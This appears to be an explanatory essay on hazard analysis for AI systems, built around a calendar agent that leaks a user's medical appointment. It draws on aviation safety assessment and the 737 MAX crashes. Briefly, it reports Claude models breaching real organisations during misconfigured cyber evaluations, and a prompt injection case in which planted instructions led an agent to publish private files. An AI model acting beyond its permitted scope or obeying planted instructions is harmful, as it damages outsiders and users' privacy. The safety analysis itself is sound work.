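# Hazard analysis for a specific AI system, and the use of generic risk catalogues

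## What a hazard analysis does that a list of risks does not

Hazard analysis is a family of engineering methods for identifying, before an accident happens, how a particular system could cause harm. The analyst starts from a description of the system and its use, and works out which dangerous states the system could get into and what could cause each one. Engineers in aerospace and defence have worked this way since at least the 1960s. An assessment of an AI system can also start from a risk catalogue, which is a general list, taxonomy or repository of AI risks compiled without a particular system in mind. The results can look alike, since both approaches tend to produce a table of things that could go wrong.

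A typical catalogue entry might read "privacy leakage". *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a specific case, in which a language model agent resolves scheduling conflicts and can read a user's calendar, move events and send email. The user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals details of the appointment, even though nobody has attacked the system.

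A hazard analysis of this agent should produce a statement like "the email about a moved meeting can tell colleagues the title of a medical appointment". That is also privacy leakage, but described in more detail. The cause is that the agent writes its emails with the whole calendar in view, and the condition is that a private event conflicts with a shared one. The affected person is the user, who never agreed to tell anyone. The designer can intervene between the agent reading the calendar and sending the email. Doshi and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, or making the user confirm any email that would contain private information.

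A catalogue entry can also mislead an assessor. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reproduces sample categories from AI ethics and AI safety taxonomies. One of them, "Information Hazards", concerns private or safety-critical information that is in a model's training data or that someone could infer from it. But the agent read the appointment from the calendar moments earlier, not from its training data. An assessor who took the entry literally would test whether the model had memorised strangers' personal details, might well find nothing, and would then pass an agent that sends people's diagnoses to others. An assessor who read the entry more broadly would include the calendar, but only by thinking about what this agent reads and whom it writes to, which is already the start of a hazard analysis.

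### Harm, hazard, failure mode and risk

AI papers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, a practice Khlaaf (2023) criticizes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. The terms have different meanings in safety engineering, and an analysis that confuses them tends to go wrong early.

**Harm** is injury or damage to people, property, rights or the environment. In the example, the harm is that colleagues learn about the user's treatment. Calendar agents can also cause more ordinary harms. *PEARL* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for time management, lists missed deadlines, lost opportunities and damage to working relationships.

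A **hazard** is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. For the calendar agent, one hazard is that an outgoing email contains details of an event that does not involve the recipient. Whether this causes harm depends on conditions outside the system. If the event is a haircut, probably nobody minds. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one hazard analysis method, draws the same distinction between hazard and harm using a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard to prevent.

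A **failure mode** is a way in which a part, step or function fails to do what it should. For example, the agent might move the wrong meeting, or the email tool might report success without sending anything. A failure mode can cause a hazard, but many failure modes are harmless, and some hazards occur without any failure. Leveson and Thomas warn against including failures such as "brake failure" in a list of hazards. Brake failure is one possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who lists it as the hazard can easily miss less obvious causes.

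The same confusion appears in the AI literature. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that the most capable AI systems are safe, points to inconsistencies in how people treat goal misspecification, where developers give a system the wrong objective. It is unclear whether this is a hazard in itself or only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming. By the handbook's rule it looks more like a cause, and it would then be more useful to ask which dangerous state it produces, and in which system.

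A **risk** is a hazard together with how severe and how likely its harm is. As a made-up example, suppose an office's calendar agents email 200 notifications a week, one in 1,000 includes a detail from somebody's unrelated event, and one in 20 of those details concerns health. A stray detail then goes out about once every five weeks, and a medical one about once every two years. An employer might tolerate the first rate but not the second. No general catalogue can supply either figure, because both depend on what this office keeps in its calendars and how its agents write their emails.

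Readers from business risk management may know a wider meaning of "risk". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as dangers. The safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 instead defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The paper gives priority to Guide 51 for safety work, and the definition above does the same. By this definition, many of the "risks" listed in AI catalogues are kinds of harm or hazard, with no likelihood attached.

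*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) divides AI risk assessment into two stages: identifying the hazards, then evaluating their likelihood and severity. Catalogues and hazard analyses are mostly alternative ways to do the first stage. A mistake there is serious because nobody estimates the likelihood of a hazard that is not on the list.

### Meeting the specification and still being hazardous

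Khlaaf argues that a system can do what its designers intended and still be unsafe, because system requirements differ from safety requirements. A system requirement specifies what the system must do to satisfy its users' needs or its designers' intent, while a safety requirement limits the harm the system may do in the process.

Her example is an automated car. The system requirement is that the car gets into the right lane for an upcoming turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle at about a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. If the car changes lanes in time for its turn but forces a lorry travelling at a legal speed to brake harder than that, it has met its system requirement and violated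 its safety requirement, even though no part of it has broken. Finding the 2-metre limit requires asking who else is on the road and how the manoeuvre affects them, because the limit can't be derived from the system requirement.

The calendar agent has the same structure. Its purpose is to resolve the conflict and tell the participants, and the embarrassing email did both. Doshi and colleagues derive the missing rule by asking what each person involved values. The other attendees value timely news, so the agent must notify them promptly of every change. The user values privacy, so notification emails must contain only essential details (time, location, title and description) and leave out private information, such as the personal reason for a change, unless the user has authorised it. The leaking email satisfies the first requirement. The second is easy to misread, because it permits a "title"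 and the leak may consist only of a title. The developer has to understand that the agent may share the moved meeting's title but not the appointment's, which is obvious only to someone who has thought through the conflict.

If a team writes the privacy rule into the specification, the leak becomes an ordinary failure that testing can catch. A good team does this once it has the rule, and Khlaaf places safety requirements alongside the system requirements once the risk assessment has produced them. The distinction still matters because someone has to think of the rule first, and tests against a specification only catch violations of rules that are already in it. Using a second model to screen outgoing emails for sensitive content has a similar limitation. As Doshi and colleagues observe, the developer would have to anticipate the problem in order to install the filter, and the filter could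 still miss a sensitive title or block a harmless one.

Khlaaf extends the argument to "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue human values, which she treats as one more kind of system requirement. She says that developers who present it as safety have equated safety with a system meeting its intent. A defender of alignment research could reply that human values include not hurting bystanders, so a properly aligned system would avoid hurting the lorry driver too. Khlaaf answers that even a specification written to prevent harm leaves unexplored hazards, especially in systems this complex, so the risk assessment remains necessary. The calendar agent supports her on that point, since even a system with a purpose as innocent as rearranging meetings can have hazards. It does not settle whether every version of alignment is merely a system requirement, but the analysis is needed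 either way.

Older engineering has many such cases. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on touchdown. Sensors in the landing legs supplied the touchdown signal, but deploying the legs also generated false signals. Engineers could expect these signals, yet the software requirements did not mention them. The software registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. In another case, a rental car company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices as designed, and the disabled cars halted the ferry system until enough tow trucks arrived. Checking the device against its specification would not have revealed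 the problem, which arose from where people took the cars.

### Where the two practices come from

Engineers developed hazard analysis for machines that were too dangerous to learn about through accidents. According to Leveson and Thomas, they first applied systems theory, the idea that properties such as safety arise from how parts interact, to the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. The American military issued the first edition of its standard for this work, 22 pages long, on 15 July 1969, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information*. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) described the early identification of hazards, and their elimination or control, as the principal contribution of system safety. The standard is still in force, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a 106-page revision from September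 2023 as the current one. Most of the traditional hazard analysis techniques were already more than fifty years old when the *STPA Primer*, an introduction to a newer technique, appeared.

AI risk catalogues come instead from surveys of the ethical and social effects of machine learning and from collections of incidents. Weidinger and colleagues published one such survey, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, in 2021. Khlaaf cites it as an attempt to collect all the possible harms, and objects that work of this kind does not show how the harms apply to a specific system. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* summarises a scheme that divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AI. Ziosi and colleagues name several current catalogues, including the AI Risk Repository and the AI Risk Atlas, along with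 two ongoing collections of incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

Some work on AI risk does use methods from safety engineering. Critch and Russell, for instance, built their taxonomy of society-scale AI risks with the help of fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace an unwanted event back to its causes. But this borrowing has been patchy, even at the companies with the most resources. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reviewed how developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI described their search for hazards in their safety frameworks. It found that they described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method.

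### The question for an assessor, and four places to start

Someone assessing a particular AI system therefore has two bodies of work to draw on, and needs to know what each can establish about that system and in what order to use them. Established practice allows both. Ziosi and colleagues note that assessors can identify risks from existing taxonomies and repositories or by more open-ended means, such as asking experts and the people affected. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the edition of the military standard that the 2023 revision amends, requires engineers to find hazards through a systematic analysis of the hardware and software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the operating environment. It also has them consider accident data and lessons from similar systems, but the analysis of the system itself is central.

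Established methods of hazard analysis start from different places. Aviation engineers start from functions, which for the calendar agent would include resolving a conflict and notifying the attendees. Makers of medical devices start from use, meaning who will use the device, for what purpose, and what misuse the makers can reasonably foresee. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process, such as reading the calendar, choosing a new time and writing the email. System-Theoretic Process Analysis starts from control, meaning who or what gives commands to whom, and based on what information.

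## Describing the system, its uses and its limits

All four starting points depend on a written description of the system. Analysts need to list the functions before they can ask how each one fails, and list the people and software before they can ask who commands whom. The description should cover the system boundary (the line between what the analysis covers and what it treats as surroundings), the functions, the users and other affected people, the connected tools and data, the conditions of use, the misuse the makers can foresee, and the harms that count. Gaps in any of these tend to lead to missed hazards.

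### The calendar agent and its tools

Doshi and colleagues' agent, which leaked the medical appointment, looks for conflicts after each edit to the calendar. A conflict often has several reasonable solutions, such as delaying, cancelling or rescheduling a meeting. The agent may also negotiate by email. It uses a language model instead of fixed rules because it needs this flexibility. Its three tools list all events with their details, modify the details of a given event, and send an email to an address.

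An assessor should record what these one-line tool descriptions reveal. The listing tool returns every event to the model, including the medical appointment, while it handles the meeting with Bob. The email tool accepts an address, and its description does not restrict that address to the meeting's attendees. The editing tool changes a calendar entry but not the arrangement it records. If the agent moved the medical appointment instead of the meeting, the calendar would show the new time while the clinic still expected the patient at noon.

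Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool carry labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and how trustworthy its output is. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents, currently offers only optional hints of this kind, but an assessor can fill in the labels by hand. For the listing tool they would be "read-only", "private" and, for trust, "mixed", because most calendars let other people send the user invitations. The trust label matters because the text a tool returns often goes straight into the model's input. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish them, and a meeting invitation could carry planted instructions too.

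The table below completes the description for an invented office, since the original example specifies a purpose and tools but no workplace.

| Part of the description | Entry for the calendar agent | What goes wrong later if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The model, its instructions, the three tools, the calendar, and outgoing email up to the moment someone reads it | The team tests the model and overlooks harms that need a tool or a recipient |
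| Functions | Detect a conflict, choose a solution, negotiate by email, change the event, notify attendees | Nobody asks how an unlisted function, such as negotiation, could fail |
| People | The user, other attendees, people whom an event mentions, outside parties such as the clinic, the employer | Harms to people who never touch the agent stay off the list |
| Tools and data | Three tools with their labels; event titles, notes, times and addresses | Nobody can trace how a private detail gets into an email |
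| Conditions of use | One user per agent, one company, one time zone, calendars in English | The team relies on test results from one setting in another |
| Foreseeable misuse | The user approves proposals without reading them; a colleague's own agent answers the emails and moves the meeting again | After an accident, the team blames the user for behaviour it could have expected |
| Harms that count | The list in the next table | The team finds a hazard and then argues over whether embarrassment matters |

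### From what people value to a list of harms

To find the harms, Doshi and colleagues first list the stakeholders, direct (the user) and indirect (the other attendees). They then write down what each stakeholder values and invert each value to get a harm. The first and third rows below come from the two values behind their privacy and notification rules. The other rows come from applying the same step to more people and values.

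| Who | What they value | The harm |
|---|---|---|
| User | Privacy | Colleagues learn private information |
| User | Keeping important commitments | The user misses a treatment or a deadline |
| Other attendees | Timely news of changes | They learn of a change too late to adjust |
| Other attendees | Control over their own time | The meeting lands at an hour they cannot make |
| People whom an event mentions | Privacy | Attendees of another meeting learn of, say, a disciplinary hearing |
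| Employer | Confidentiality | Someone outside the company learns of a planned deal |

The inversion helps to separate harms from the behaviour that causes them. Doshi and colleagues also mention that the agent could overwrite a critical event or reschedule a high-priority meeting. These are actions, and each could lead to several of the harms in the table or to none. Analysts work out later, in System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which actions are unsafe and which rules would prevent them.

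The procedure depends heavily on its first step, because if a person is left off the list of stakeholders, their values and the harms derived from those values are left out too. It also favours values that people readily mention. Someone asked what they want from a calendar assistant will probably talk about saving time and may not think to mention receiving their medical treatment, even though a missed treatment is the most serious harm in the table.

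### The operational design domain

An operational design domain sets out the conditions of use in which a system is designed to work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where an approval for motorways in clear weather does not extend to city streets or storms. Khlaaf argues that AI assessments mostly lack an equivalent and audit a system's general properties instead. She contrasts this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Her version for AI has five categories, each with sample subcategories.

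The first is the application. Khlaaf lists 17 domains, and the calendar agent belongs under "Productivity and Education". She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, even where the same risks recur, because their sources and consequences differ. If a hospital gave this agent to its surgeons, the application would become human health, and the event that the agent moves might be an operation. (Models without a fixed use make this demand much harder to meet.)

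Khlaaf's category of users and agents includes the end user, the people whose data the system processes, the owners of the data and the model, and the workers who label training data. Every attendee is a data subject of the calendar agent, although none of them chose to use it. She also lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", because a vague claim that a person oversees the system can hide risks. In the leak, the user could correct the new time for the meeting with Bob but had no role in checking the email.

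Khlaaf uses "vector" to mean the surface through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as data, the model, software infrastructure, an interface or the way a company distributes and maintains the system. The leak runs from input data, through the model, to the email interface. Her list separates input data from training data, a distinction that would have helped the assessor who looked only for memorised personal details.

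Khlaaf requires assessors to consider every category of protected characteristic, even where they perceive no risk. This rule is useful for a scheduling tool, where the relevance of these characteristics is easy to miss. Calendar entries can reveal health status, pregnancy, religion and political opinion, all of which are on her list of 19 characteristics. Some users are also more exposed than others. A user with weekly hospital appointments will have more conflicts between private and shared events than a healthy colleague, and so more emails that could leak private information.

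The last category, assets, covers what an organisation needs to protect, including data, tools, money and staff, with attention to confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the calendar agent, the assets include at least the calendar data, the email account and the attendees' working time. Overwriting an event damages the calendar's integrity even if no private information leaks.

Khlaaf turns the categories into columns of a hazard table. In one entry, the hazard is that a training dataset does not properly represent some groups, the trigger is the use of a skin cancer classifier on non-white skin, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. The other fields contain human health, end user, training data, race and data. The calendar leak fits the same format. The trigger is a conflict between a private event and a shared one, the characteristic is health status, and the effect is that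 colleagues learn about the treatment.

Khlaaf asks assessors to go through all the categories and subcategories and consider how they interact, but even for a single application, her sample subcategories yield tens of thousands of combinations. In practice, someone has to choose which ones to examine, and the scheme gives little help with that. The five categories also don't cover the conditions a system operates in. An assessor could fill in all of them for the calendar agent without recording how many time zones it handles or whether it may write to people outside the company. Khlaaf encourages users to add their own categories, and "operating conditions" seems the obvious one to add. Each entry there should state a limit and what happens beyond it, for instance that the agent hands any meeting with outside guests back to the user.

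### Drawing the boundary around the model alone

The easiest mistake in describing the system is to put only the model inside the boundary, because the model is the new and unpredictable part and a team can test it by sending it prompts and grading the answers. Suppose a team assesses the calendar agent this way and grades the email to Bob, which is polite and accurate and tells him the new time. A grader who does not know which events Bob is entitled to know about has no reason to fail it. The email is harmful because of where its information came from and who receives it, and both are outside the model.

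Doshi and colleagues argue that the risks of agents stem less from single tool calls than from how tools, data and context combine. Khlaaf similarly objects that methods that examine one component at a time do not account for failures that emerge at the level of the system. Testing the model is still useful, but it covers only one part of the system, so the team needs a separate argument about the whole system.

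Evaluations of AI models also need a system boundary, and a mistake in setting it can harm outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Such evaluations are designed on the assumption that real organisations are outside the system and the model's actions cannot affect them, which was false in this case. A hazard analysis of the model alone could not have exposed the error, because the error was in how the test environment was connected to the rest of the world.

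A better way to set the boundary of the analysis is to trace the system's actions forward to anyone they could harm, and its inputs back to anyone who can write them. For the calendar agent, this brings in the recipients of emails and the senders of invitations. The team still has to leave some things out, because an analysis that included the mail provider's servers and the clinic's booking software would become too large to finish. Whatever the team leaves out becomes an assumption, such as "the agent cannot edit other people's calendars". The team should write down each assumption, name someone to check it against the installed system, and check it again when a tool or permission changes.

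### What European law asks for

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, throughout its life cycle. According to the National Law Review, the standalone high-risk category includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that rearranges office meetings probably falls outside this category, but Article 9 is still useful for checking a description of the system.

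The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The provider must then estimate and evaluate the risks from both that use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Misuse appears only in this second step, but a provider has to identify a risk before estimating it, so the system description should cover misuse from the start. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* lists a characterisation of the AI system as the first requirement of Article 9, although the article itself names no such step.

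iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, a preview of a draft European standard, reproduces the Act's definition of "intended purpose", which is wider than many developers would expect. It includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales material. If a sales page promised that the calendar agent would "look after your whole life" (an invented slogan), the provider could hardly treat a medical appointment as an unusual case. Foreseeable misuse can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The draft adds that it can be unintentional.

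Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. These can include risks that involve outsiders. For example, the maker of the calendar agent cannot redesign the clinic's booking system, but it can stop the agent from moving medical appointments. The provider must also consider the knowledge and training to expect of whoever deploys the system, the likely context of use, and any adverse impact on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. The description of users and conditions should include all of these.

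The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for standalone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028. CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow establishment of national authorities. A timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum, or FPF (2026), lists forthcoming Commission guidelines on Article 9(10), which lets providers combine these duties with the risk management that other EU laws require.

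The standard meant to support Article 9, prEN 18228, is also unfinished. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026), its drafters completed a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to comment. The draft entered the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies collect comments, on 7 May 2026, and iTeh lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the German comment period as 11 September to 11 November 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which a positive enquiry replaces the formal vote and any comments are held for the next version, so a flaw raised this autumn could remain in the first edition.

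Following prEN 18228 will create a legal presumption of conformity only once the standard is published and the EU cites it in its Official Journal. The companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along and applies from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. For now, an assessor can use prEN 18228 as a guide to good practice but not as proof of compliance. Its clauses on risk identification sensibly cover the system's intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and risk-related characteristics before hazards.

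### When people disagree about which harms count

Some disagreements come from the definition of harm a team has adopted. The draft standard counts any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person suffers no detriment and never finds out. The leaked appointment is therefore a harm under the draft even when every colleague reacts kindly. But the draft counts damage to property only where it can affect someone's health or rights, and it does not cover risks to organisations. A sale that the employer loses because the agent moved a meeting would therefore usually not count as harm, though it could under the broader definition used here, which includes property. A team that borrows tables from several sources can mix the two definitions without noticing.

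Other disagreements are between people. The user of the calendar agent may want notifications to give no reason for a change, while Bob, who has to rearrange his afternoon, may feel entitled to one. In the procedure of Doshi and colleagues, the analyst eventually decides which harms are important enough to address, and that decision could well depend on whether anyone has asked Bob how the change affects him.

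In *Who Sees the Risk*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) tried to use language models to map such disagreements. They had GPT-4o list the stakeholders for three AI uses, then had a model predict, for each stakeholder, which risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas applied. They counted a conflict whenever at least two stakeholders differed on whether something was a risk. This happened for 20 of 30 risks in fraud detection, 14 of 25 in autonomous vehicles and 10 of 47 in medical diagnosis.

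These figures are weak evidence of how often real people disagree, because no real stakeholders took part. The method could also produce conflicts by accident. The researchers reworded each stakeholder's description in several ways and kept a risk only if the model predicted it for every wording that produced any risks. One missed prediction could therefore remove a risk for patients but not for surgeons, which would count as a conflict between them.

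The format for recording reasons is more useful than the counts. Each judgement is written as a rule, with supporting reasons after "if" and opposing reasons after "despite". Two stakeholders sometimes cite the same fact on opposite sides. For example, one might see no risk if a human reviews every decision, while another sees a risk despite that review. They then disagree about how much the review achieves, which a team can investigate.

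Real consultation can use the same format. The draft standard describes consultation as seeking views before making a decision, and it lets organisations such as advocacy groups stand in for people the system is likely to affect. It also allows assessors to consider people's perceptions, without treating them as decisive, when judging whether a right has been interfered with. So the team may overrule someone, but it should record the objection. For the calendar agent, a hypothetical entry might cover emails that say only "moved because of a private appointment". The user counts this as a harm because colleagues will guess. Bob does not, because he sees "busy" on other people's calendars every day. The entry should give both reasons, the decision, who made it, and what would reopen it, such as a complaint. If the team decides that the harm does not count, the entry should stay on the list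 so that a later reviewer can tell it was considered and rejected, not overlooked.

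## Working from functions, as aviation does

The calendar agent's description lists its functions, including "notify attendees". In a functional hazard assessment, analysts take such a list and work out how each function could fail and how severe the effect would be. Aircraft makers do this early, often before choosing the computers and sensors that will perform each function, and they update the assessment as the design develops.

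The usual reference is ARP4761A, guidelines that the standards body SAE International issued in December 2023. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the ARP4761 methods as one way to show that an aircraft's systems are safe, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains much of the same process.

### From a function to a severity class

A thrust reverser, for example, redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. The analyst lists its function for the whole aircraft ("slow down on the ground") and then for the system ("redirect thrust after touchdown").

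Analysts then apply guide words, which are prompts for thinking of ways a function can deviate from what it should do. Companies' lists differ, but "lost", "wrong", "unintended", "late" and "undetected" cover most cases. The reverser might not deploy, deploy on only one side, deploy in flight, or deploy several seconds after touchdown. It might also deploy while the cockpit display shows it as stowed. Aviation calls each resulting state a "failure condition", which is close to a hazard as defined earlier.

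The analyst then describes the effect in each phase of flight. An unintended deployment could injure a mechanic if the aircraft is parked, or make the pilots lose control if it is in the air. The description covers effects on the aircraft, the crew, the passengers and people on the ground, and anything that could lessen or worsen those effects, such as bad weather. Analysts can take into account the crew's ability to notice and correct a failure, but the FAA then also wants them to consider what happens when the crew respond late or not at all.

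Analysts also need to examine functions in combination, because losing two at once can be worse than losing either alone. An aircraft can land without its thrust reversers or with weakened brakes, but with both problems it may overrun a short, wet runway.

The International Federation of Airworthiness describes safety assessment as seven questions. It links the first three (what the system is, what it does, and what can go wrong) to functional hazard assessment. The fourth, what happens if it goes wrong, also belongs there because the analyst needs the answer to choose a severity class.

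| Severity class | Typical effect | Probability target per flight hour | Development level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | A large reduction in safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | A significant reduction in safety margins or increase in crew workload, possibly with injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
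| Minor | A slight reduction in safety margins or some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less, for reference only | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

A target of 10⁻⁹ means one occurrence in a billion flight hours, averaged over all aircraft of the type. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours, so no test programme could demonstrate the figure directly.

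The FAA traces the number to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. It was impractical to check this by adding up every hazard, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one a hundredth of the total rate, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record. An AI developer who copied the number would be relying on a 1960s aircraft accident rate and an assumed count of aircraft failure conditions, which have nothing to do with AI.

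The development levels in the last column set how thoroughly a company must define requirements, review the design and test the result. Engineers can find the design errors in a simple system by testing every state, but they cannot do this for a complex one, so the FAA asks for more rigorous development as the possible effects become more severe.

### Dividing the target with a fault tree

An analyst can use a fault tree to divide a target among the causes of an unwanted event. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the event, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is nearly exact when the probabilities are small. If two causes must coincide, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the causes are independent.

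Suppose a reverser can deploy in flight only if a lock has failed and a false command then arrives. The lock might have failed weeks ago without anyone noticing. In the FAA's arithmetic for such pairs, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is already present, combined with a second failure at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If the lock fails once in 100,000 hours on average (an invented figure), mechanics have to check it about every 100 hours to keep the chance of a hidden failure to 1 in 1,000. The inspection schedule for one lock thus follows from a target for the whole aircraft. If another combination of failures could also deploy the reverser, the probabilities of the two combinations together could not exceed 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

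The multiplication fails when the causes are not independent. For example, a fire might destroy the lock and short-circuit the command wire. The FAA lists other common causes, including loss of power, mistakes in the requirements, and a faulty sensor that supplies several systems. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure, and it treats a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent.

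The same problem arises when a developer puts a filter behind a language model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model makes a harmful error in 1 of 1,000 outputs and the filter misses 1 in 100 errors. If the two failures are independent, a harmful output gets through once in 100,000 outputs (10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵). If the filter instead misses 1 in 10 of this model's errors, because the same inputs cause both to fail, the rate rises to one in 10,000 (10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴).

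A few shared blind spots are enough to do this. If one in eleven of the model's errors came from inputs that always fool the filter, and the filter caught 99 per cent of the rest, it would miss 10 per cent overall. Even if it caught all of the rest, it would still miss about 9 per cent. The developer should therefore test the filter on errors that this model has made, because a filter could score 99 per cent on a general collection of bad outputs and still share the model's blind spots.

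Under the FAA's definition, a developer who had not shown that the model's errors and the filter's misses were independent would have to treat an error and a miss as one failure. The developer could then claim no benefit from the filter, and the rate would stay at 1 in 1,000. That seems too strict for an office assistant but reasonable where people could die.

These rates are also per output, while aviation's are per flight hour. A service with 1,000 outputs an hour and a rate of 10⁻⁵ produces a harmful one every 100 hours on average, so it does not meet aviation's target for major failures.

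### The 737 MAX and its assumptions about pilots

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Both were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both flights a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading.

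Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's new engines tended to pitch the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When a sensor measured too high an angle in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

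The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's safety assessment while the crash investigations were still under way. It reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had considered unintended MCAS activation and classed it as "major" in normal flight. Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them on all its models.

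Boeing checked the class with pilots in a simulator, but it produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. On the real flights, the false sensor readings also set off the stall warning, which shakes the captain's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had not simulated these warnings, and the stabiliser safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not include them.

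The pilots were the safeguard against an MCAS fault, as the filter is the safeguard against a model's errors. The false reading that activated MCAS also made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong, so the fault and the weakened safeguard had a common cause.

The NTSB found that pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on either accident flight or on the flight before flight 610. On that earlier flight, a different crew had the same sensor fault in the same aircraft. After several MCAS activations, the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and the crew completed the flight by trimming manually. This was the remedy Boeing expected, and it worked, but the crew did not apply it immediately. On flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the final six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few. The Ethiopian crew seem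 to have used the cutout switches early on, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and the flight data suggest that the switches were back on shortly before the crash.

Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, having decided in March 2016 to revise it to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speeds. The Indonesian investigators' final report, as quoted by the aviation site AirInsight, gives the new limit as 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. Press coverage reposted on a pilots' forum, in the thread *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, gives the old limit as 0.6 degrees. By that account the limit roughly quadrupled, allowing much more movement than the original safety assessment specified.

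The official accounts differ on how well Boeing reassessed the hazard. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated it again in a motion simulator after the change and kept its classification at "major", and Boeing said its simulator work had included movement to MCAS's maximum authority. But AirlineRatings reports that the Indonesian investigators found Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5 degrees nor repeated false activations. It is unclear which account is right about the full movement. Neither suggests that anyone tested repeated activations together with the other alerts, which is what the crews faced. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) listed reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second.

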